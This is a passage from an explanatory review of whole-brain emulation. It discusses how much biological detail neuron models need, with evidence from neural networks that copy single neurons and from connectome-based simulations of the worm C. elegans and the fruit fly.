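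Neither model, as described above, represents the neuron's shape. A compartment model divides the neuron into pieces, applies equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's to each, and adds a current between neighbouring pieces that is proportional to the difference in their voltages. A hundred compartments would take about 120,000 operations per millisecond by Izhikevich's count.

### How well simple models predict recorded spikes

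Reproducing a type of firing pattern is easier than predicting when a particular cell will fire. Jolivet and colleagues (2006) tried to predict the spikes of 24 neurons in slices of rat cortex. They injected an irregular current into each cell, similar to what thousands of active synapses might produce. Their model smoothed the current to get a voltage and compared that voltage with a threshold that moved after each spike. It predicted up to 75% of the spikes to within 2 milliseconds when the current fluctuated strongly. Even a perfect model would miss some spikes, because a real neuron's spike times vary when it receives the same current again.

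This is a good result for such a simple model, but the electrode delivered the current straight to the cell body. In a living brain, most excitatory signals arrive on the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's input, and these signals can affect one another before they reach the cell body. The experiment suggests that a model needs only a few variables to predict spikes from the current at the cell body, but it didn't test how much detail a model needs to calculate that current from the signals arriving on the dendrites.

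### A deep network that copies one neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron's response is when its dendrites are included. They trained artificial neural networks to copy a neuron and looked for the smallest network that could.

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions match the examples. Beniaguev and colleagues gave their networks a record of recent input spikes and trained them to predict the neuron's voltage and whether it would fire in the next millisecond.

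The first task was to copy an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit (one between the input and the output) was enough.

They then turned to a detailed compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex. Each dendritic compartment has 12 kinds of ion channel. The dendrites form 639 segments, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse. The simulated input was random and varied widely, up to the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

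Ordinary networks failed to copy this cell, even when they were wide and deep. Beniaguev and colleagues succeeded with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to successive stretches of time. It had seven layers of 128 units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, a web page from ELSC, their research centre in Jerusalem, puts the size at 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons", which are simple neural network units, not spiking neurons.

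The main measure of accuracy is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. The network scored 0.9911.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the neuron is silent in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Beniaguev and colleagues set the network's threshold so that it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which is about two false alarms a second for a cell that fires about once a second. This count exaggerates the problem, because it includes spikes predicted only one millisecond late, an error that would rarely matter.

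The network also explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. That error is smaller than the noise that London and colleagues estimated in living rat cortex, although a systematic error of the same size could still matter.

### What the NMDA receptors contributed

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. The excitatory synapses in the model contained both AMPA receptors, which pass current whenever the transmitter glutamate binds to them, and NMDA receptors, which also need the local voltage to be raised because a magnesium ion blocks their pore at rest. The NMDA current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of one input therefore depends on recent inputs nearby on the same branch, and two nearby inputs can have more effect together than they would on separate branches.

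When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied the cell just as well, scoring 0.9913. They had increased the input to keep the cell firing about once a second, so its simpler behaviour was not just due to silence. The network used for an integrate-and-fire neuron still could not copy the cell. Without NMDA receptors, synapses on the most distant dendrites had almost no influence on the output.

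A single branch was much easier to copy. A network with one layer of four hidden units was enough for a branch with nine synapses containing NMDA receptors. One of these units responded most strongly when the synapses were active in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. The network also predicted the peak voltage, with a correlation of 0.99, for regular sequences that were very unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

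So the whole cell is complicated mainly because it has many branches, each of which combines its own inputs nonlinearly before the branches meet. The review's five-compartment neurons have too few compartments to keep dozens of branches apart, so they would merge inputs that the real cell processes separately.

### A much smaller copy of the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper bound on the size needed. Their training might have missed a smaller network, or a different design might allow one. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

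*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a far smaller copy made using the same data. The table shows roughly how many adjustable parameters each design needed to score at least 0.991 on the same test.

| Design | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 10,000,000 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
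| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,000 |

The convolutional network has no memory, so it has to work out the neuron's condition afresh from a long record of past inputs. The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron keeps a set of numbers that fade at different rates, as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a cell. At each step, a small neural network combines the latest inputs with these numbers and proposes an update. Roughly,

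new value = κ × old value + (1 − κ) × update, with κ = exp(−Δt / τ).

For a fading time τ of 25 milliseconds and a step Δt of one millisecond, κ is about 0.96, so the memory loses about 4% of its old value each step. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate copy needed 10 to 20 of these memory values, with fading times that could reach at least 25 milliseconds. Izhikevich's model has two variables, and the integrate-and-fire neuron has one.

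The smallest design adds up the inputs on each branch before combining the branches. The model stayed accurate with this simplification, which suggests that inputs within a short stretch of dendrite combine almost by simple addition. But the grouping had to follow the cell's real shape, and performance fell when Spieler and colleagues ignored which inputs were neighbours. A modeller using this shortcut would need to know where on the neuron each synapse sits, which an electron microscope can show without any molecular measurements.

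The smaller copy greatly reduces the estimated computation needed to simulate the same neuron. If each parameter takes two operations per millisecond, the first network needs about 20 million operations per millisecond, while the smallest needs about 16,000, plus a few thousand to track the inputs. Under the roadmap's two price trends, a forecast based on the first network would place emulation 11 to 20 years later than one based on the smallest.

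Operation counts and speed can differ here too. A compartment model with 639 segments takes at least 770,000 operations per millisecond by Izhikevich's count, which is fewer than the first network takes. Yet Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. A likely reason is that graphics processors are very fast at the large, regular multiplications that neural networks use.

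### What a copy of a model leaves out

Both groups copied a computer model rather than a living cell, so an accurate copy will repeat any errors in the compartment model of the rat's neuron. The copies also leave out everything the compartment model omits, including long-term plasticity and changes in gene expression.

The copies do not reproduce the currents inside a neuron, so a network of them could emulate the brain only at the level of neurons, and only if each copy responded correctly in every condition the brain encounters, which is hard to guarantee. Spieler and colleagues say their model's parameters have no direct biophysical meaning, so a modeller could not represent a drug that blocks one ion channel by adjusting a parameter for that channel. The modeller would need to retrain the copy on a compartment model that included the drug.

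Training a network to imitate a neuron also takes computation. Beniaguev and colleagues trained each of many candidate networks for two to seven days on a cluster of graphics processors. Nobody would train a separate network for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but it is unclear how many different neurons could share one, since a model built from the average properties of several neurons can behave unlike any of them.

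### Rules for changing synapses

A model that runs for more than a few seconds has to change its synapses. Many models use spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. If Δt is the time from the input to the spike, the change in strength is

Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt / τ) when Δt is positive, and Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt / τ) when it is negative.

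For example, if A₊ and A₋ are both 1% of the synapse's strength and τ is 20 milliseconds, an input 10 milliseconds before the spike strengthens the synapse by 0.61%. An input 10 milliseconds after the spike weakens it by the same amount.

This rule takes little computation, because the model only has to store how recently each cell fired and can update a synapse when a spike occurs. Izhikevich mentions a simulation of 100,000 neurons that used it, in which groups of neurons came to fire in repeating patterns with millisecond precision. Knowing whether a rule is correct is much harder. Many experiments have found that the change in a synapse also depends on firing rate, chemical signals such as dopamine, and where the synapse is.

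Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found such a difference within single neurons by following individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the upper dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as their neighbours, while those on the lower dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron itself fired.

A point neuron does not represent upper and lower dendrites separately, or which synapses are close together. It might therefore match experiments on spike timing but strengthen the wrong synapses when it has to learn. A modeller could keep the point neuron and label each synapse with its branch and learning rule, but would then have to calculate at least some of the activity on each branch.

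Changes that last for days usually require the cell to make new proteins, so gene expression matters too. Coda, Gräff and colleagues (2025) altered the chemical packaging of a gene called *Arc* in neurons that had been active while mice learned to fear a place. Making the gene less accessible weakened the memory, and making it more accessible strengthened it. This shows that the state of a gene can affect how well an animal remembers, but the gene may not record what the animal remembers. The *Arc* protein helps to adjust synapses, so the details of the memory could be stored there.

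### Chemicals that the wiring diagram omits

*Everything and More* (Mandelbaum 2022) argues that a connectome would not be enough to reproduce a mind, though many philosophers and futurists have hoped it would be. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, and hormones such as testosterone and cortisol. These chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or turn a whole circuit on or off. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum finds it implausible that chemistry could alter the basic function of every neuron without affecting thought.

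Mandelbaum concludes that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. Either consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, in which case software could not have it, or the mind depends on functional properties below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. In the second case, an emulation would need much more information than a wiring diagram contains, and if it had to copy every molecule, he thinks the project would be infeasible for a very long time. He does not claim to know that the biological theory is true.

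His argument works against anyone who relies on the wiring diagram alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom's finer levels of detail already include chemical concentrations.

As a claim about how much a simulation requires, the argument has the same weakness as McLean's, since a process can matter without taking much information or computation to include. Testosterone, for example, reaches the brain in the blood, so a simulation might need only one number for its level throughout the brain and one for each cell type's sensitivity to it.

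A simulation may also have to include glia. Neuroscientists had usually assumed that noradrenaline, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, affected synapses by acting directly on neurons. In slices of mouse hippocampus, Lefton, Papouin and colleagues (2025) found that it instead acted on astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, which then released a chemical signal that weakened nearby synapses. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed noradrenaline's receptors from astrocytes, but not when they removed them from neurons.

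A model without astrocytes could still reproduce this effect by letting noradrenaline weaken the synapses directly, after a suitable delay. That model would fail if an astrocyte's response depended on its own recent history, because the same amount of noradrenaline would then have different effects at different times. The modeller could add a variable for that history, but experimenters would first have to find out whether it is needed, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that measurements of neuromodulators across many cells are still sparse.

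### Whether cells store memories internally

Some neuroscientists claim, more radically than Mandelbaum, that part of a memory's content is stored inside neurons and not in the synapses between them. If they are right, even a connectome with perfectly measured synaptic strengths would lack some of a person's memories.

One piece of evidence comes from the cerebellum, which helps to time movements. Johansson and colleagues (2014) stimulated the input fibres of single cells in ferrets, then gave a second signal after a fixed interval. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right time. All the fibres had fired at the start of the interval, so nothing in the input seemed to mark when the pause should come. Johansson and colleagues concluded that the cell itself had learned the interval.

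Bédécarrats and colleagues (2018) extracted RNA from sea slugs that had become more sensitive after electric shocks, and injected it into untrained slugs. The untrained slugs then stayed withdrawn for longer when touched. But a stronger reflex is a general change, which a chemical might cause without carrying any details of the shocks.

Ryan and colleagues (2015) trained mice to fear a chamber and then gave them a drug that blocks protein production. The mice later showed much less fear in the chamber, and the cells that had been active in training lacked the usual strengthening of their synapses. But when the researchers activated those cells with light, the mice froze in fear, so some information had survived without the stronger synapses. That information could have been stored in the connections between the cells rather than inside them. The cells were still connected in a specific pattern,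 which a connectome would record, and Ryan and colleagues suggested that this pattern held the memory.

Other experiments have changed memories by changing synapses. Nabavi and colleagues (2014) taught rats to fear stimulation of a particular set of nerve fibres. They removed the fear by stimulating the fibres in a pattern that weakens synapses, and restored it with a pattern that strengthens them. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) used light to shrink synapses that had recently grown in the motor cortex of mice, and the mice lost the skill they had just learned. Shrinking synapses that had grown during a different task did not remove the skill.

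Another reason to expect synapses to hold most of the detail is that they can change individually. Someone who learns the name that goes with a face has to respond differently to that face and not to others. Changing some of a neuron's thousands of synapses can produce such a selective response. Changing a single chemical level in the cell body would alter the neuron's response to many inputs at once, unless other molecules specified which synapses to change.

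The best reply is that these experiments show that an animal needs the right synapses to express a memory, but not that synapses hold the only copy. Synaptic proteins last for days or weeks and some synapses disappear, but memories can last for decades, so a cell might contain instructions for rebuilding what it loses. However, no one has found a molecular code that could list thousands of synapses and their strengths. The evidence favours synapses as the main store of detailed memories, with the cell's internal state affecting how they change and how long they last.

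### Slow variables are cheap to compute and hard to measure

Slow processes may add little computation if the model can update them rarely. The table compares several additions to a human brain model, assuming that each update takes 100 operations and that the brain has 86 billion neurons, 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses and a volume of 1.2 litres.

| Addition | Values to track | Updates per second | Extra FLOP/s |
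|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neuromodulators in each cube of tissue 0.1 mm wide | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 proteins or RNAs in each neuron | 8.6 × 10¹² | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 molecules at each synapse | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 molecules at each synapse, updated every 0.1 ms | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10,000 | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

The first three add little to the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of the review's five-compartment scenario, and even the third adds only about 1%. The fourth covers the same molecules as the third but multiplies the scenario's total by more than 100. The roadmap's estimates for chemical levels of detail are so high partly because Sandberg and Bostrom update every concentration 10,000 times a second.

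A modeller can update a variable once a second only if it changes little within a second and depends on the average of faster events. The total amount of a protein in a neuron probably qualifies. The calcium that triggers plasticity at a synapse does not, because it rises and falls within a fraction of a second and its timing can determine whether the synapse strengthens or weakens. The model would have to update the calcium many times a second but could update its slower effects less often.

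Values stored for each synapse take up the same memory however rarely they are updated. Ten extra values of four bytes each would increase the storage for a synapse from 16 bytes to 56, and the total for a human brain from 2.7 petabytes to about 9.5. In an event-driven simulation, where memory is already the main limit, the extra storage would matter more than the extra arithmetic.

The larger problem is measuring the starting values. The simulation in the third row of the table requires 1.7 × 10¹⁵ of them from one person's brain, and electron microscope images contain very little of this information. Expansion microscopy makes tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it can preserve labels attached to particular molecules. The technique may eventually supply some of the missing data.

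Researchers might not have to measure everything directly. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were stronger, so researchers could at least estimate strength from a scan of the structure. Nobody has shown that images reveal the rest of a synapse's chemical state, including how readily it will change.

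Even a complete molecular scan would record only one moment. Researchers have to study living tissue to learn how fast each quantity changes and in response to what. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and collecting wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individual animals. Modellers could then remove one biological detail at a time from a model and test whether its predictions get worse.

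## What have simulations of small, mapped brains shown?

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the brains of a few small animals, including the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly. They can use a diagram to simulate the brain with its real connections and very simple neurons, then compare the simulation's activity with the living animal's. This tests whether that level of detail is enough to produce the right behaviour. Nobody can yet run the same test on a whole mouse or human brain.

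When such a model fails, the effect on a forecast of the computing required depends on the reason. If the model lacks a biological mechanism, adding it may take more computing. If the equations are right but the modeller doesn't know how strong each synapse is, the model needs more measurements but about the same amount of computing. If the modeller made a wrong assumption, correcting it may take no more computing.

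### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

An adult *C. elegans* hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues now count about ten complete maps, covering both sexes and five stages of development. Still, no model of the worm is generally accepted as an emulation.

Computing power is not the obstacle to simulating the worm. The worm has roughly 7,000 synapses, so even with the five-compartment neurons of the review's more compute-intensive scenario, a real-time model would need less than 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can provide.

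A wiring diagram leaves out much of what determines a neuron's response. An electron microscope shows that one neuron forms a synapse on another, but often not whether the synapse excites or inhibits, or how strongly. It also doesn't show how the receiving neuron turns its inputs into activity.

In *Why Is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Stiefel and Brooks (2019) use the worm and the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion as examples of small nervous systems that neuroscientists have studied thoroughly but still do not completely understand. They blame this mainly on parameters that vary and change with experience. They also argue that large simulations usually lack a clear hypothesis to test, that different levels of organisation in the brain call for different methods, and that each species' brain is adapted to a particular way of life.

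The complaint about hypotheses matters less for emulation, which aims to reproduce a brain whether or not the model tests a theory. The point about parameters is more serious, but it suggests that modellers of the worm lack data and gives no reason to think they need finer detail.

### Activating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons became active when hit by a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron for a fraction of a second and watched the others. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict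 statistical test.

They then activated the same neurons in a computer model. It took the strengths of its synapses from the wiring diagram and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and it used common assumptions about timing. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have larger responses in the worm. Overall, though, the match was poor. Randi and colleagues measured it by

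R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response).

The model based on the wiring scored below zero, on a scale where a perfect model would score 1 and a model that predicted the average response for every pair would score 0.

Unknown synaptic strengths explain part of this failure. When Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to their measurements, without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor.

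Signals that travel outside synapses explain another part of the mismatch. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other messengers that diffuse through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that release far fewer of these messengers. The wiring model matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, as expected if the missing signals were part of the problem, but the match was still poor.

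The neuron RID has effects that the wiring diagram misses. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the model predicted that activating it would have no effect on three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. They have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

Randi and colleagues searched the whole data set and found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only outside synapses. They consider this a lower bound, because many pairs may use both routes. Signals within these 53 pairs took about as long as signals within other pairs, so a modeller can't treat all signals outside synapses as a slow change in background chemistry.

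This failure points to missing detail, but adding that detail, in the form of a few thousand direct links between neurons, would hardly slow a model of the worm. Finding the links takes much more work because electron microscope images don't show them. They may also matter less in larger animals. Randi and colleagues note that diffusion suits an animal as small as the worm and that a mammal's larger brain might limit how far or how fast such signals travel.

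It is unclear how much of the remaining mismatch comes from errors in the model. Responses varied between trials in size, timing and even sign, and no model could predict all of that variation. The wiring diagrams came from other worms. The engineered worms crawled at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so their nervous systems may have worked differently. The model's assumptions about timing and about how each neuron responds may also be wrong.

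Randi and colleagues recorded brain activity in other worms without stimulating them, to see which neurons tended to be active together. Synapse counts alone predicted this badly, the wiring model did somewhat better, and a simulation built from the measured responses did best.

Modellers have since begun to use these measurements as a test. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, modellers stimulate simulated neurons one at a time and compare the resulting map with the real one. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also makes a comparison, but notes that its simulation contains no signalling outside synapses.

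### Worm models that crawl

A worm model can pass the much easier test of crawling like a worm. The open-source project OpenWorm has worked towards this for years. Its overview, *OpenWorm*, describes connecting a framework for simulating the nervous system to a simulated body that moves through fluid or gel. A University of Washington thesis, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, combines the worm's complete wiring diagram with models of muscles, posture and feedback from the body. Its virtual worm moves forwards or backwards when given the appropriate neural stimulus or push.

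BAAIWorm (2024) represents its neurons in more detail than the wiring model or the fly models described below. It divides each neuron into compartments with realistic shapes and ion channels, and connects the nervous system to a virtual body in a three-dimensional environment. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as a real worm does. According to its preprint, *MetaWorm*, the modellers based the neurons' shapes, wiring and population activity on experimental data.

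According to a passage reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2025), the modellers first collected data on 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement, modelled each neuron and connected them. They report that the model was then accurate only in structure and its network did not yet behave realistically. They got realistic dynamics by optimising the model afterwards, so the realistic activity did not all follow from the parts.

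BAAIWorm's neurons had compartments and ion channels, but this finer detail did not produce the right network activity by itself. The modellers still had to adjust the network, and the added detail gave them more parameter values to find. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it falls well short of the review's threshold for a whole-brain emulation.

Crawling is weak evidence about the level of detail, because circuits with very different parameters can produce the same rhythm. A harder test would be to silence the same neuron in the model and in the animal and compare the effects.

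### A fly brain with one free parameter

Experimenters have run many tests of this harder kind on a model of the fruit fly's brain. Before that model existed, some researchers expected a fly model to need detailed neurons. In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) proposed that an effective insect emulation would have to combine the wiring with ion-channel models of neurons or some other realistic treatment of their dendrites.

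Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, left all of that out. They built a leaky integrate-and-fire model of 127,400 neurons from the fly connectome and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Each neuron's voltage decays towards a resting value of −52 millivolts over about 20 milliseconds, and the neuron spikes if its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. When it spikes, the input to each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, up if the synapses are excitatory and down if they are inhibitory, then fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

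The 0.275 millivolts is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues took every other number from earlier research or from the connectome, and they did not train the model.

They first tested feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire. Activating them on only one side made the MN9 on the opposite side fire more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food. The result depended on the wiring. When the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run with the correct connectome, but in only one run out of 100 after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths.

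The table shows how some of the model's other predictions compared with experiments on living flies.

| Test | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar: do they respond in the model? | 10 of 10 |
| The same ten, each able to trigger extension: do they activate MN9? | 8 of 10 |
| Five of these that feeding requires: does silencing each cut MN9's firing by over 20%? | 3 of 5 |
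| 106 cell types activated with light: does the proboscis extend? | 101 of 106 |
| Six neurons whose silencing should weaken the response to water | 5 of 6 |
| Five water-responsive neurons whose silencing should not | 4 of 5 |

Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. The fourth row overstates the model's skill, because most of the 106 cell types have no effect on the proboscis. Only 14 made it extend, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87%. The model did better, finding 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Without these tests, its accuracy was 84%.

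Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neuron, Ir94e, helped attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to cancel a strong taste of sugar.

The model also matched experiments on a separate circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but only JO-CE strongly activated it in the model. Calcium imaging in living flies gave the same result. Three inhibitory neurons seem to cause the difference in the model, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

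Like these responses, some more complicated kinds of activity have emerged from simple units and real wiring. A fly tracks its heading with a ring of neurons, in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Collins describes a 2017 spiking model in which Kakaria and de Bivort reproduced this behaviour. The patch is a simple short-term memory that no single neuron has.

### Where the fly model failed

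The failures in Shiu's model are informative because the researchers could often guess the cause. Activating Phantom, an inhibitory cell type, triggers feeding in real flies but had no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In a real fly, activating Phantom may therefore release MN9 from inhibition. But every neuron in the model is silent until it receives input, so Scapula was not firing and there was no activity for Phantom to suppress.

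If that explanation is right, the cause is a wrong assumption, which a modeller could correct by giving every neuron a normal background rate of firing, without adding compartments or chemistry. The new difficulty would be finding out each neuron's rate.

Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides. When they reduced, only in Usnea, the activity of a gene that neurons need to process neuropeptides, the effect was the same as silencing the cell. So this failure probably does come from detail missing from the model, and the missing mechanism resembles the one that Randi and colleagues found in the worm.

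The model and its tests also left a lot out. Shiu and colleagues expected the model's exact firing rates to be wrong, so they tried a range of input strengths and mostly checked whether a neuron responded at all. They did not test learning, and the model's connections never change. None of its neurons fire without input. The model ignores the shapes of neurons and has no gap junctions (direct electrical connections), which flies use.

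The model has not reached the lowest goal in the roadmap's hierarchy that involves a running brain, because a silent brain does not show the basic activity of a waking or sleeping fly. It also does not meet the review's minimal standard, which requires diverse cell types. But it has shown that integrate-and-fire neurons are good enough to predict which cells matter in at least two circuits that lead from sensation to movement.

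### Why the fly model seemed to do better than the worm's

Surprisingly, wiring predicted a lot in a brain of more than 100,000 neurons and little in one of 302, but the tests were very different. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, most of them with no known role in a shared behaviour. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about pathways with strong connections and a clear output. A model can answer many such questions correctly and still predict the sizes of responses badly.

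Nobody has given the fly model the test used for the worm. That test matters because analyses of the fly's wiring differ on how widely signals would spread. Some find short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread throughout the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead finds small groups of neurons that mostly act independently, so stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. According to the paper, researchers will have to stimulate neurons in real flies to find out how well signals spread.

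There may also be real differences between the animals. Many of the worm's neurons signal with graded changes in voltage rather than conventional spikes, and many send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner. Both traits make it harder to build a working model from a wiring diagram.

### Training a fly's visual system to detect motion

Shiu's model gave every neuron the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the properties vary and found them by training the model on a task. They modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons do not spike in the real fly, so the model gives each neuron a single voltage that leaks over time and determines the graded signal it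 sends to connected neurons.

The connectome reduced the number of unknowns from more than a million to 734. The remaining unknowns were each cell type's resting voltage and time constant, which sets how fast its voltage changes, and the strength per synapse of each connection between two types.

Lappalainen and colleagues showed the model clips from an animated film and adjusted its 734 parameters until a small additional network could compute from the simulated neurons' activity how each part of the picture was moving. They used no recordings of neural activity. They repeated this process to produce 50 models with the same wiring but different parameter values, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies.

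For 32 of the cell types, biologists know whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also identified the fly's main motion detectors, called T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the neurons supplying their input have no preferred direction.

By removing parts of the method, the researchers could see what each one contributed:

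- With the real wiring but random parameters, the models still got most preferences for brighter or dimmer light right. They did badly on the direction of motion.
- With training but only a rough map of which types connect to which, the models predicted neural activity poorly.
- When all excitatory neurons shared one set of parameters and all inhibitory neurons another, the models did no better than those with random parameters.
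- Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and the four subtypes of T5 into another, did no harm.

So at this level of detail a model of motion vision needs distinct cell types, but not all the distinctions that biologists draw. None of these changes altered the kind of neuron in the model or how much computing it took to run.

However, training did not always produce the right answer. A neuron called T4c prefers upward motion, but in some of the 50 models it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for models with the correct preference, 5.316 for those with the reversed preference and 5.357 for those with none. The reversed models were less than half a percent worse at the task, presumably because the additional network had learned to interpret the reversed signal. A modeller who saw only task performance would have had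 little reason to reject them.

### When a connectome leaves the activity undetermined

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron A excites B, B excites C, and B and C each multiply their input by an unknown factor. The task requires C to output 6 when A outputs 1. The factors could be 2 for B and 3 for C, or 6 for B and 1 for C. The wiring and behaviour are the same in both cases, but B is three times as active in the second. Recording B alone would determine both factors, since C's output is already known.

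Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a general theory of this problem for networks with feedback loops. One artificial network, the "teacher", stands for a brain whose connectome is known. They train a second network, the "student", which has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, to reproduce the teacher's activity. The preprint of their full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that a connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a particular task.

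Encouragingly for emulation, recording from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity left by missing information, according to an abstract for a talk on this work listed by the seminar site World Wide. The size of that subset should depend on how much the neurons' activity overlaps. If a thousand neurons rise and fall together in about ten shared patterns, recordings from a few dozen well-chosen cells might be enough to work out the rest, but they would not be if all thousand varied independently.

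In the fly's visual system, for example, T4c cells are known to prefer upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues found that keeping only the models that reproduced this preference was enough to get the responses of two other cell types right as well.

They also found that simulations based on a wiring map are more accurate when each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated these as brains with known wiring, and trained copies with the same wiring on the same task. When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, activity in the copies matched the originals with a correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. This is encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

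Both results are limited because the teacher and the student follow the same kind of equations, and the student has every connection the teacher has. In the worm, fitting the strengths and signs of the known connections did not produce a good match. Modellers can use more recordings to find missing numbers, but if a model lacks some of the brain's signals, they must also add those signals.

The number of solutions also depends on how much error the modeller accepts. *ApproxBrain* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of neurons that can perform a task in a model constrained by a connectome. Removing one neuron from a known circuit raised the error to 0.912, and the circuit could no longer perform the task. Replacing that neuron with a different one brought the error down to 0.078. The search found only one minimal working circuit when the allowed error was 0.05, but at least three when it was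 0.10.

### Virtual flies with bodies

The brain models of Shiu and Lappalainen have no bodies. Other researchers are now connecting models of the fly's nervous system to realistic virtual bodies, so that the body's movements change the model's sensory input. They don't know many of the numbers they need, such as how strongly each motor neuron contracts its muscle. To fill these gaps, they increasingly use deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error until the virtual fly moves like a real one.

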